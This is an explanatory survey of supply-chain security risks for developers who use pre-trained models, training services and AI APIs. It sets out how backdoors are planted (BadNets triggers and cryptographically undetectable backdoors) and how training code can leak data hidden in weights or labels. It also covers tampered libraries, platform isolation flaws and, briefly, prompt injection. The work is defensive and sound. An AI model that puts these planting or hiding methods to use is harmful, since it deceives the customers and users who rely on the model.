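# Security risks of pre-trained models, training services and black-box AI APIs for the developers who build on them

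## Three ways to use a model made by someone else

A pre-trained model is an AI model that one organisation has already trained for general use and that others build into their own products. Suppliers provide such models, train them to order, or sell access to them over the internet. A downstream developer is a person or firm that builds a product on a supplier's model, such as a company that adds a speech-to-text model from a public website to its dictation software, or a two-person start-up whose product sends every customer question to a large AI company and displays the answer. Both depend on a model they did not make and can only partly examine, but their users, and often the law, hold them responsible when the product fails. The security problem is what harm a hostile or careless supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, can do through that dependence, and how much of it the developer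 can detect in time.

### What a model is

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, rather than written instructions. It computes y = f(x, w), where x is the input (such as a photograph or a sentence), w is the full set of weights and y is the output (such as a label or a reply). The function f is ordinary code and is often public. Two models with the same f but different w can do entirely different jobs.

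Training is the search for a useful w. A training program usually starts from random weights, runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a large model, it repeats this many billions of times, which requires more computing than all but a few firms can pay for. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that the developer starts with somebody else's finished weights and continues training on a small set of examples from one field, such as radiology reports. Inference is using the finished model to turn an input into an output, without changing the weights.

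Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, starts from this point in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025). It explains that a neural network's learning is spread across countless weighted connections rather than stored at particular places in memory. A firm can therefore have every number in a model and still be unable to say how the model will respond to an untested input.

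### Download, commission or call

The first way is for developers to download a model's weights from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people publish models, and run them on their own machines, with or without fine-tuning. They do this mostly to save money. In *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) describe engineers who reuse finished models to avoid the cost of training. The researchers examined eight hubs and judged the defences of that time insufficient to secure the models on them.

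A developer can also pay a training service. The developer sends its data to the service, which trains or fine-tunes a model on it and provides either the weights or just the right to use the model. The BadNets experiments of 2017 showed that a dishonest trainer can return a model with hidden behaviour.

The third way is to use a black-box API. The developer's program sends an input x and receives an output y, but the developer has no access to the weights w, the training data or the system behind the API.

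| | Downloaded model | Training service | Black-box API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | Only the developer, if it runs the model on its own machines | The service sees the training data; whoever hosts the finished model sees the users' data | The supplier sees every request |
| Who holds the weights | The developer has a copy, as does the publisher | The service during training; afterwards the developer too, if the contract provides for delivery | The supplier |
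| Who can change the model after delivery | The developer; the publisher only if the developer's software fetches a new version | The developer, if it runs its own copy; otherwise the service | The supplier, at any time |
| What the developer can inspect | Files, weights and behaviour; often not the training data | Its own data, the behaviour, and the weights if it has them; not the training run | Inputs, outputs and whatever documents the supplier provides |

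Encryption protects an API customer's request in transit, but CoSAI points out that models generally need unencrypted data, so the host normally has to see the content. The host can also change its serving set-up without notice, which may change the model's behaviour in ways customers cannot detect. Running the model in-house avoids both problems but makes the organisation fully responsible for verifying the hardware, software and model.

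Real products combine these approaches. A developer who fine-tunes a model through a supplier's website and then calls the result over the internet is using both a training service and an API, and takes on the risks of both. Someone who runs downloaded weights on rented cloud servers adds another supplier, the cloud company.

It is hard to tell how many firms use each arrangement. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 19.95 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. INE, Spain's statistics office, reported 21.1 per cent for Spain in the first quarter of 2025. But when statisticians ask where the AI came from, the choices are "bought ready-made", "modified" or "developed", and none of these separates an API from a download. The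 surveys also cover firms of every kind, most of which use AI without building products on it.

With those cautions, the closest match for downloading and adapting a model is open-source AI that a firm's own staff modified. In one INE table, 11.17 per cent of AI-using firms used such AI, while 43.29 per cent bought ready-to-use commercial AI and 7.31 per cent had their own employees develop it. These figures are uncertain, because another INE table gives in-house development as 21.99 per cent overall and 35.02 per cent in the largest size class.

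The nearest proxy for the use of training services is hiring an outside firm to develop or modify AI. Statistics Lithuania's *Digital Economy and Society in Lithuania* puts this at 1.8 per cent of all enterprises in 2023, compared with 2.2 per cent that bought ready-made AI and 1.5 per cent that modified open source. Ready-made purchases also lead in older European figures. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 53 per cent of AI-using firms bought ready-made in 2021. Ipsos' *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, which let firms name several sources, found 59 per cent buying ready-made, 38 per cent hiring outside developers and 20 per cent building fully in-house. Most firms probably get their AI from somebody else, but none of these figures measures how many of them call an API.

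### Four ways for a product to fail

Suppose a firm sells a door lock that uses a supplier's face recognition model, and the lock opens for a stranger.

The cause may be an ordinary error with no attacker involved: the stranger looks like a tenant and the light was poor. Testing works reasonably well for such errors. If the test photographs resemble the faces at the door, the error rate in the test will be about the same as in use, and the firm can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

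The stranger may instead have brought an adversarial example, an input crafted to make a sound model go wrong, such as a printed pattern designed by studying the model's responses. In this case, the supplier trained the model properly and nobody has changed the weights since. Switching to another honest supplier may not help much, because models that nobody has tampered with also have such weaknesses.

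A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes a demonstration in which researchers used a particular pair of eyeglasses as the trigger for a face-recognition system. Such a system can work perfectly on faces without those glasses, and a normal set of test photographs contains nobody wearing them, so high test accuracy is not evidence against a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must first gain access to the training data, the training run or the weights, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has.

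Finally, the model file may have been malicious. CoSAI warns that some file formats, such as Python's pickle, allow a file to run code on the computer that loads it. In that case, the recognition may work perfectly, but the attacker controls the firm's server and sent the command to open the door.

People who confuse these risks run the wrong check. Even a good scan for hostile code in the file will not show whether the weights contain a backdoor, such as one triggered by a pair of glasses. A model that resists adversarial examples may still arrive in a file that contains hostile code.

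Some attacks fit more than one category. Lohn includes a picture that shows a university campus at full size but a triceratops after software shrinks it to the 299 by 299 pixels that one well-known image classifier requires. The attacker crafts the input, as with an adversarial example, but the vulnerability is in the resizing code, not the model's weights. Defenders who know to look for this attack can easily detect and block it.

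### Who can prevent, who should check, who pays

"Responsible" can mean that someone could have prevented a flaw, that someone should have checked for it, or that someone has to pay for the harm. In the lock example, a technician at a training service plants a backdoor in the model, which only the service could have prevented. The lock maker had the job of testing what it bought, and it did, but the model passed because nobody in the test wore the glasses that trigger the backdoor. Then a burglar wears them, and the owner of the building claims against the lock maker, the only company it has a contract with. The lock maker may or may not get its money back from the service.

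Early policy writing was mostly about checking the parts that developers take from others. Lohn wrote his brief for the US government at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. He argued that machine learning depends on shared datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries. Google's engineers had cut their translation product's code from 500,000 lines to 500, but those 500 lines depend on a library of 2.5 million lines, along with data and models that the team linked to. A developer in that position can hardly find out who shaped all the parts. Lohn wanted public bodies to do much of the checking. They would list the models, data and libraries that critical systems use most, keep a repository of known-good versions, and pay for contests in detecting tampered models. He found only one such contest, run for the US intelligence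 community on very simple image models.

Lohn argues for urgency by analogy. The actual attacks in his brief all hit conventional software, such as an open-source library with two million downloads a week whose new maintainer rewrote it to steal Bitcoin. For pre-trained models he had only laboratory demonstrations, and he concedes that it is difficult to know exactly how serious the risks are. The brief also covers only public resources that anyone can download, so it leaves out paid training services and APIs.

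Five years later, CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) also covers commercial services, and assigns most of the checking to the companies involved. The framework responds to a familiar dispute over who is to blame when an AI system fails. CoSAI's announcement of it, *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), describes the model provider blaming the configuration, the cloud provider pointing to its customer, and the application team citing the model's limits. The framework divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and names exactly one accountable party for each activity.

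CoSAI describes how responsibility is divided when a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack in which text fed to the chatbot overrides its instructions. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate to contain the damage. The application developer is responsible for input checks and limits on data access, which should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot had to classify the data, decide what the chatbot could access, and have a plan for incidents.

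The customer's share of this responsibility depends on the arrangement. Someone who buys a finished application such as ChatGPT has no duties at the model layer. A developer who builds on a managed platform, which is roughly the API case, has to evaluate the model, choose the vendor, and answer for the application's design and safety. A firm that runs its own copy is responsible for procurement, licensing, deployment and model safety. This division is reasonable, but it requires API customers to evaluate a model they cannot inspect. To help with this, CoSAI says model providers should supply documentation of the model and its training data, results of bias tests and attack exercises, and a list of software components. These documents are useful, but most are self-reported by the supplier.

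CoSAI's framework assigns responsibility less clearly than its rule of one accountable party suggests. In the summary matrix, CoSAI marks every layer as provider-managed under every operating model, including the one where it also marks the same layers as customer-owned. The detailed tables in the appendix are clearer. The implementation plan starts with an inventory of a firm's AI systems, which can be difficult because some developers ship AI components without knowing it.

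CoSAI deliberately leaves the question of who pays to contracts and the law (in Europe, several separate laws), and advises customers to write remedies into their agreements with each supplier. It does cite one case that shows that claims tend to fall first on the business that deployed the model. A Canadian ruling made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot told him something that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The advice about contracts suits a firm that buys from a cloud company and has some bargaining power. A developer who downloaded the weights from a stranger's page on a model hub usually has only a licence that disclaims liability, and often has nobody to send a claim to.

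## The BadNets experiments on outsourced training

The lock maker whose training service planted a backdoor had tested the model it bought, and the model passed. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports experiments on this situation at New York University. The researchers acted as the dishonest training service, trained image models with backdoors, and measured whether a customer's ordinary acceptance test would detect them.

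### What the customer sends and what comes back

In their threat model, which sets out what each side can do and see, the customer designs the architecture: how many layers the network has, how large each one is, and which functions it uses. The customer therefore has f but lacks the weights. It sends f and a set of labelled training examples to the trainer, who sends back weights w′. Because the customer does not fully trust the trainer, it keeps a second set of labelled examples to itself, runs the returned model on them, and accepts the model only if

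A(w′) ≥ a*

where A(w′) is the share of those held-out examples that the model labels correctly and a* is a target accuracy. The customer can take a* from what its product needs, from the accuracy of a simpler model that it trained in-house, or from its contract with the service.

The dishonest trainer has two goals. The returned weights must satisfy A(w′) ≥ a*, or the customer will reject them. They must also misbehave on the trigger. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, let c(x, w) be the label that a model with weights w gives to x, and let w be the weights that an honest trainer would have returned. Then for every x with P(x) = 1, the attacker wants

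c(x, w′) = t(x) ≠ c(x, w)

where t(x) is a label of the attacker's choosing. In words, the model has to pass the customer's test, and whenever the trigger is present it has to give the attacker's answer where an honest model would have given a different one. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can let t(x) be any wrong label.

The trainer may do anything during training, including adding examples, changing the settings or writing weights by hand. It may not change the architecture f, because the customer would notice extra layers. This makes the attack harder because it rules out the simple method of adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues instead had to find weights that made the customer's own network do both jobs. They found them by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, put the trigger on the copies,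 gave the copies false labels, and trained on the enlarged set.

### Handwritten digits

The researchers began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A normally trained network labelled 99.5 per cent of the test images correctly. In the main version of the attack, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every ordinary image. They trained 90 backdoored models, one for each way of making the network misread one digit as another.

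On clean images, the error rate of these models was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and sometimes slightly below it. On triggered images, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91 per cent of the time. In another version, the trigger shifted every digit up by one. That model averaged 0.48 per cent error on clean images, against 0.50 per cent for the honest network, so a customer comparing their accuracy would have picked the one with the backdoor. The attack worked with poisoned copies making up only about a tenth of the training data.

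### Stop signs

Gu and colleagues moved on from digits in a test collection, which can be misread without harm, to US traffic signs photographed from a car. The dataset has 8,612 images, and the network has to find the signs in each one and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The researchers tried three stickers as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. For each sticker, they trained a model to mistake a stop sign with that sticker for a speed limit sign.

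| Per cent | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs labelled correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits labelled correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warnings labelled correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

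A customer with an accuracy threshold a* of 87 per cent would have accepted all three backdoored models, but might not have done so after checking each class separately. All three are less accurate than the model without a backdoor on clean speed-limit signs, the class the attack assigned to stop signs. The model backdoored with the bomb sticker lost 12 points in that class. The averages in the table are consistent with a test set in which about 22 per cent of the signs are speed limits, so that loss lowers the average by less than 3 points.

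A target of 85 per cent accuracy for every class would have passed the honest model and failed the other three, but that number is easy to choose after seeing the results. A customer who outsources training has no honest model to compare with, and an honestly trained model will also be weak on a class if it had too few examples. An attacker who expects the check can keep adjusting the training until every class passes. Customers should still test each class because it takes almost no effort, but a failure is mostly evidence of a poor model rather than an attack.

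The researchers tested whether the yellow square sticker would also confuse a model without a backdoor. That model still labelled 82.0 per cent of stickered signs correctly. A backdoored model trained to give random wrong answers labelled only 1.3 per cent correctly, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the training.

They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a trigger added only digitally during training can work as a physical object, but one photograph of one sign is little evidence of how reliably it works across distances, weather conditions or viewing angles.

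Inspecting the network would have been only a limited help to the customer. In the digit models, Gu and colleagues could see first-layer filters that responded to the trigger. The sign models had no such filters, but groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the sticker was present. The researchers found these groups by comparing the network's activity on clean and stickered images, which a customer who does not know the trigger cannot do.

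These were laboratory experiments on image models from 2017, and the same three people played both the attacker and the customer. The experiments show that a training service could insert a backdoor with little effort, that the model could still pass a normal acceptance test, and that the backdoor can partly survive later retraining. They are not evidence that any commercial service has done this.

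### How many tests would find a trigger

The acceptance test fails to detect the backdoor because its inputs are unlikely to include the trigger. If the customer draws tests at random from inputs of which a share e contain the trigger, one test misses it with probability 1 − e, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^n.

| Share of inputs with the trigger (e) | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it once |
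|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | about 3 million |

Even these figures overstate the test's chance of exposing the backdoor, because one encounter with the trigger produces only one wrong label. The clean sign model mislabels about one sign in ten, so in 10,000 tests that label would be among roughly a thousand ordinary errors, and nobody would have a reason to investigate it. In the digit experiment, e was zero because no ordinary image has a bright pixel in that corner, so no number of ordinary tests would have included the trigger.

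An accidental fault that affects one test input in a million will affect about one input in a million in use, which the customer can probably tolerate. A backdoor can cause failures far more often in use than in testing, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. Stop signs with the trigger sticker may be one in a million in the test photographs, but every car passing the attacker's chosen crossroads will encounter one. More tests of the same kind do not fix this. Gu and colleagues recommended choosing a trustworthy provider and hoped for techniques that would guarantee the integrity of the training run itself.

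### Training code that carries out the customer's data

The customer also hands over its data. A service that trains on its own machines can copy that data, and only the contract and the service's own controls protect the customer. A more careful customer runs the outside code on its own computers or on a platform that blocks the code's internet access. Algorithmia, a marketplace where developers sold training programs, worked roughly this way in 2017, and customers could insist on programs without internet access.

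*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that training data can still leak through the model itself. The attacker writes the training code but sees neither the data nor the training run. The customer checks the finished model's accuracy and then either publishes the weights or lets people query the model. The code therefore has to store the data in the model without spoiling its accuracy.

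One method hides training data in the model's weights. The models in the experiments stored each weight as a 32-bit number, and for most of them the last 20 or so bits made almost no difference to accuracy. Once training has finished, malicious code can overwrite those bits with a compressed and encrypted copy of the data. A model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic had 2.6 million weights with room for 22 bits in each, or about 57 million bits in all, which was enough for 70 per cent of its training documents. Accuracy rose by 0.02 points or fell by 0.11, depending on the type of model.

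Two other methods add a penalty during training that pushes either the values of the weights or their signs towards a pattern that encodes the data. In a model that classified faces by gender, the sign method stored 25 training photographs almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and did not reduce the model's accuracy.

All of these attacks require access to the weights, but Song and colleagues also built one that needs only queries. The training code adds artificial images to the training set and encodes secret data in their labels, which the network memorises. The attacker later generates the same images again, sends them to the finished model and reads the data from the labels it returns. Each query to a two-class model reveals one bit, so a photograph of 50 by 50 pixels at 4 bits per pixel takes 10,000 artificial images. With 170,000 of them,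 the attack recovered 17 recognisable faces, and the model's accuracy fell from 97.44 to 96.94 per cent.

This is slow, and an owner who logs requests might notice 170,000 meaningless pictures. The training set in that experiment also grew to about four times its normal size, which a customer who pays for computing time might question. But the extra data could be explained as data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of examples to improve a model. And if the training data are medical scans, even one recovered image is a serious breach.

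The defences work better against some of these attacks than others. Customers can replace the low bits of every weight with random noise, which erases anything hidden there without changing accuracy. The penalty methods give the weights an unusual statistical distribution, but only someone who knows the usual distribution for that model will notice. The query method leaves no visible mark on the weights. Song and colleagues tell customers to demand the training code and understand what it does, but concede that reading it may not be enough because the malicious steps look so much like standard ones.

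### Tampered libraries

Even trustworthy training code depends on libraries that other people wrote. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running and training models, compared with 14 for a popular general-purpose library for fetching web pages. Attackers who get code into any one of the 305 have a way into every product built on transformers.

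Python, the language of most AI software, makes this worse. All the packages in a running Python program share the same memory, so any package can replace another's functions and variables. Conventional attacks through a library usually steal files or open network connections, and security tools watch for both. Gao and colleagues described changes that do neither and only make the model behave badly. A tampered library can replace the function that runs the model with one that returns a chosen answer when a few pixels have certain values. It can also switch a safe method of shrinking images back to an unsafe one, which again allows attacks like the one in which Lohn's image of a university campus became a triceratops when shrunk.

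A tampered library can even leak a model's weights through the images the model generates. An image of 256 by 256 pixels can hide about 24 kilobytes in its least significant bits. At that rate, stealing a model with a billion weights of two bytes each would take about 81,000 images, which makes the attack practical mainly against busy image services.

These are short proofs of concept, and most of them act when the finished model runs rather than during training. The same mechanism could also work during training, because a library that can replace one function in a training program can replace the function that loads the data. The fault may therefore not be in the weights. A clean model can pass every test on the customer's test machine, then misbehave in production because a library there is different.

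The real incidents that Gao and colleagues cite are of the older kind, such as the 2022 compromise of a package that PyTorch, one of the main AI frameworks, depended on. The malicious version could send sensitive data from users' machines to the attacker. To see how much attention developers pay to such risks, the researchers used language models to sort 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular deep-learning projects. Safeguards against supply-chain attacks came up in 1.40 per cent of the items for PyTorch and 0.87 per cent of those for Keras, another framework. About a fifth of the flagged items were false alarms, so the true shares are probably lower. The shares were similar for 50 popular Linux projects, although AI software has more dependencies.

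The most common safeguard in the projects was version pinning, where a developer fixes the exact version of each library instead of taking the newest. Most projects do it to keep their results reproducible, but it also keeps out a newly poisoned release until someone chooses to upgrade. Gao and colleagues also want people who understand both attacks on models and ordinary software security to review every dependency for code that overwrites parts of other packages. Few small firms will be able to do this for 305 dependencies.

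### Other customers on the same platform

Even when the service, its code and its libraries are trustworthy, another customer may be malicious. AI platforms run programs that their customers upload, usually on shared machines. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested how well three of these platforms isolated customers from one another, and broke the isolation on all three.

Wiz researchers uploaded a model file to Hugging Face with code in it that ran when the platform loaded the model. The platform scanned such files and labelled dangerous ones, but it still ran them. Through this code, the researchers obtained secrets that could have given them access to other customers' private models. In a separate service for hosting apps, they found they could read and overwrite other customers' stored software images. Both weaknesses were in services that run models and apps, not in a training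 service. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the attack.

Replicate, a company that hosts models and at that time also let customers fine-tune them, ran each customer's model in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the container shared a network with a trusted Replicate program that exchanged unencrypted messages with a queue of many customers' requests. Wiz's researchers inserted commands into that traffic, which let them read the prompt and answer of a request from another account and change the answer before it arrived.

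In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, three Replicate staff members, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), explain the cause of the flaw. The company knew that its internal traffic needed encryption, but believed that container isolation gave it time to add it, and had overlooked the shared network. It fixed the flaw on 2 February 2024, within a day of discussing it with Wiz and a little over two weeks after the first report. By 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from customers' models. It found no evidence that anyone else had known of the flaw or used it.

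The third case was SAP AI Core, which the business software company SAP offers for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes flaws that let an attacker take over the service and reach customers' data. SecurityWeek counted five flaws, which were reported in January and February 2024 and patched on 15 May. The exposed data included customers' credentials for their Amazon, Microsoft and SAP accounts, so an intruder could have moved from the AI platform into customers' other systems. Wiz argues that AI platforms are especially prone to such flaws because running a customer's model amounts to running whatever code the customer supplies.

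Wiz found all three sets of flaws by looking for them, and the companies fixed them, so these cases show only that theft was possible. Intruders do seem to be interested in such platforms. TechTarget reports that Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in its app-hosting service in June 2024 and had to reset keys and access tokens. After the 2024 repairs, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) presented another flaw, in NVIDIA software, that let a malicious container break out at the cloud company DigitalOcean and also affected Replicate. The companies have since fixed it.

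### Fine-tuning when the weights stay with the provider

The services Gu and colleagues had in mind in 2017 rented out computers on which customers trained networks of their own design. Customers of fine-tuning services supply only the examples. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, customers uploaded examples and got a private version they could call through the API, while OpenAI kept the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, launched in October 2025, fine-tunes openly published models and lets customers download the trained weights. Both kinds of service matter to a buyer in 2026, but providers often revise their offers, so it is worth confirming whether the customer gets the weights before sending any data.

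A backdoor is easier to plant if the weights never leave the provider. The BadNets attacker had to fit it into an architecture that the customer had fixed and could inspect. A dishonest host can put a separate trigger detector in front of the model, where no customer will see it. The host can also add the detector after the acceptance test, which covers only the model served that day. The calculation about rare triggers still applies, and the customer can no longer examine the weights.

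A host that can already read the training data has no reason to hide it in the weights. The danger arises when an honest host runs someone else's training program. The program's author never gets the weights, so the low-bit and penalty methods don't work, but the query method still does if the author can sign up as an ordinary user of the finished product.

When a firm only calls an API, the provider has to guard against tampered libraries, but the firm still suffers the results if the provider fails. The firm cannot review or pin the libraries on the provider's servers, where the model runs and where most of the attacks that Gao and colleagues demonstrated take effect.

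A firm that downloads its weights after training has its data on the shared platform only during the training run. If it leaves the weights there, its exposure to other customers grows, because its model and every prompt and answer are also on the platform for as long as the product is on sale. Ben Sasson and Riancho advise platforms never to rely on containers as the only barrier, and to add stronger separation such as virtual machines. A customer cannot check the separation from outside, but it can ask the provider which barrier it uses and get the answer written into the contract.

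## Whether a customer can prove that a delivered model is clean

The BadNets models passed the customer's accuracy test, but the backdoor left traces inside the network that a customer who holds the weights might find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no inspection will find in any feasible amount of time.

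In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, which approves or refuses each loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key. With it, the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It can then sell these changes to people the bank would have refused.

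### What "undetectable" means

Let Train be the honest training procedure that the bank asked for. It returns a classifier h, where h(x) is 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs, (Backdoor, Activate). The company runs Backdoor in place of Train, and gets a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a new input x′ such that

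‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The first condition keeps the change small, with γ as the limit, and the second reverses the classifier's answer.

Now let A be any inspection program that receives a classifier and returns 1 if it considers the classifier backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

Here n is a security parameter, which works like the length of an encryption key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. An efficient inspector that flags 90 per cent of the backdoored models will also flag about 90 per cent of the honest ones. An accuracy test is one such inspector, so an undetectable backdoor passes it.

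A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no inspector can detect it just by sending inputs and reading outputs, as an API customer does. It is white-box undetectable if no inspector can detect it even with the complete model, including every weight.

A backdoor can also be non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many applications before and after the company altered them still cannot alter a new one to trigger the backdoor without the key.

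### A backdoor that opens with a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software publishers use to show that a file comes from them. The signer keeps a secret key sk and publishes a verification key vk. The signer can use sk to compute a signature σ for any message, and anyone can use vk to check it. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message without sk, even after seeing signatures on many others.

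The company first trains an honest classifier h and generates a signing key sk with a matching verification key. It divides every input into three parts, x = (w, y, σ), where w holds most of the application, y is a single bit, and σ is n bits that hardly affect the meaning, such as the lowest digits of numbers. The delivered classifier h̃ checks whether σ is a valid signature of (w, y). If so, it returns the answer that y encodes. Otherwise it returns h(x). To get a loan approved, the company sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) with sk and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

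The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible. Reading the code of h̃ doesn't help, because it contains only vk, which can't be used to sign. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help either, so the backdoor is non-replicable. The proof works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already relies on this assumption.

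A bank that reads the network can still see that it contains a signature checker, which a loan classifier doesn't need. The customer in the BadNets experiments fixed the architecture in advance, and so would have had a good chance of noticing one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, where the checkers might look fairly natural, but they do not prove that these checkers would escape a white-box inspection.

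The input also needs room for the signature, which takes 512 bits for one common type. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 brightness values, and their lowest bits can hold the signature without any visible change. A loan form with five short fields has much less room, so the bank illustrates the idea but is not a likely target for this version of the attack.

Training the delivered model a little further would not reliably remove the backdoor. The signature checker never accepts on ordinary data, so in most versions further training leaves its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can make a whole network immune to further training by combining three copies of it with a majority vote. A small change to any single weight then affects at most one copy and never the vote, so the gradient is zero. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning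 such a network changes nothing.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method of training networks with a single hidden layer. Such a network computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the entries of gᵢ and x pairwise and adding up the results. The training program draws the entries of each gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then leaves them alone. It trains only the weights wᵢ.

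The dishonest company picks a secret vector bk and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds bk to the input. In that example, this shifts the cosine by three and a half full turns, which reverses its sign. All the other cosines reverse too, so their sum changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval. The company has used the bank's data and followed the prescribed algorithm, tampering only with the random numbers.

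An inspector would have to notice that the gᵢ do not come from a normal distribution. They look normal in almost every direction and bunch together at regular intervals only along bk, which the inspector does not know. Detecting this pattern is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which earlier work had shown to be as hard as finding approximately short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same lattice problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers, so anyone who could detect this backdoor efficiently could probably also break that encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a more common kind of unit, based on the assumption that a different problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

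Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The company adds the same key, bk, every time, so anyone who has one application from before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get the key. A bank that had such a pair could prove the fraud by trying the key on other applications.

### How far the theorem reaches

The cryptographic assumptions are unproven, but banks and governments rely on similar ones, so challenging them is not a promising way to dispute the result. The range of models is a more serious limit. The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose random numbers are fixed at the start. Modern image and language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the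 starting weights could survive such training and remain undetectable.

The theorem also shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who poisons training data, as the BadNets researchers did, usually leaves statistical traces, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such attacks would probably not meet their definition of white-box undetectability. The inspector in that definition has only the model. A real bank also has loan records, and may notice that a surprising number of defaulters applied for amounts with odd final digits, or may learn of the backdoor from a former employee of the supplier.

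A scan can prove that a model has a backdoor by finding a trigger that works, but the theorem implies that no efficient scan can prove that an arbitrary model has none. The same applies to certificates of robustness. Even if the bank had asked for a training method that leaves no adversarial examples, it could receive a model that looks exactly like that method's output but has, near every input, an adversarial example that only the holder of the key can find.

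### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks of any depth, provided the supplier obfuscates them before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand the code. A supplier has an honest reason to obfuscate a network, because weights can reveal trade secrets and training data. In the paper's procedure, the supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest supplier adds the backdoor just before the obfuscation.

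They assume a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient program can distinguish their obfuscated versions. This is not enough by itself, because a backdoored circuit gives different outputs from the clean one on some inputs. They therefore also need a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random.

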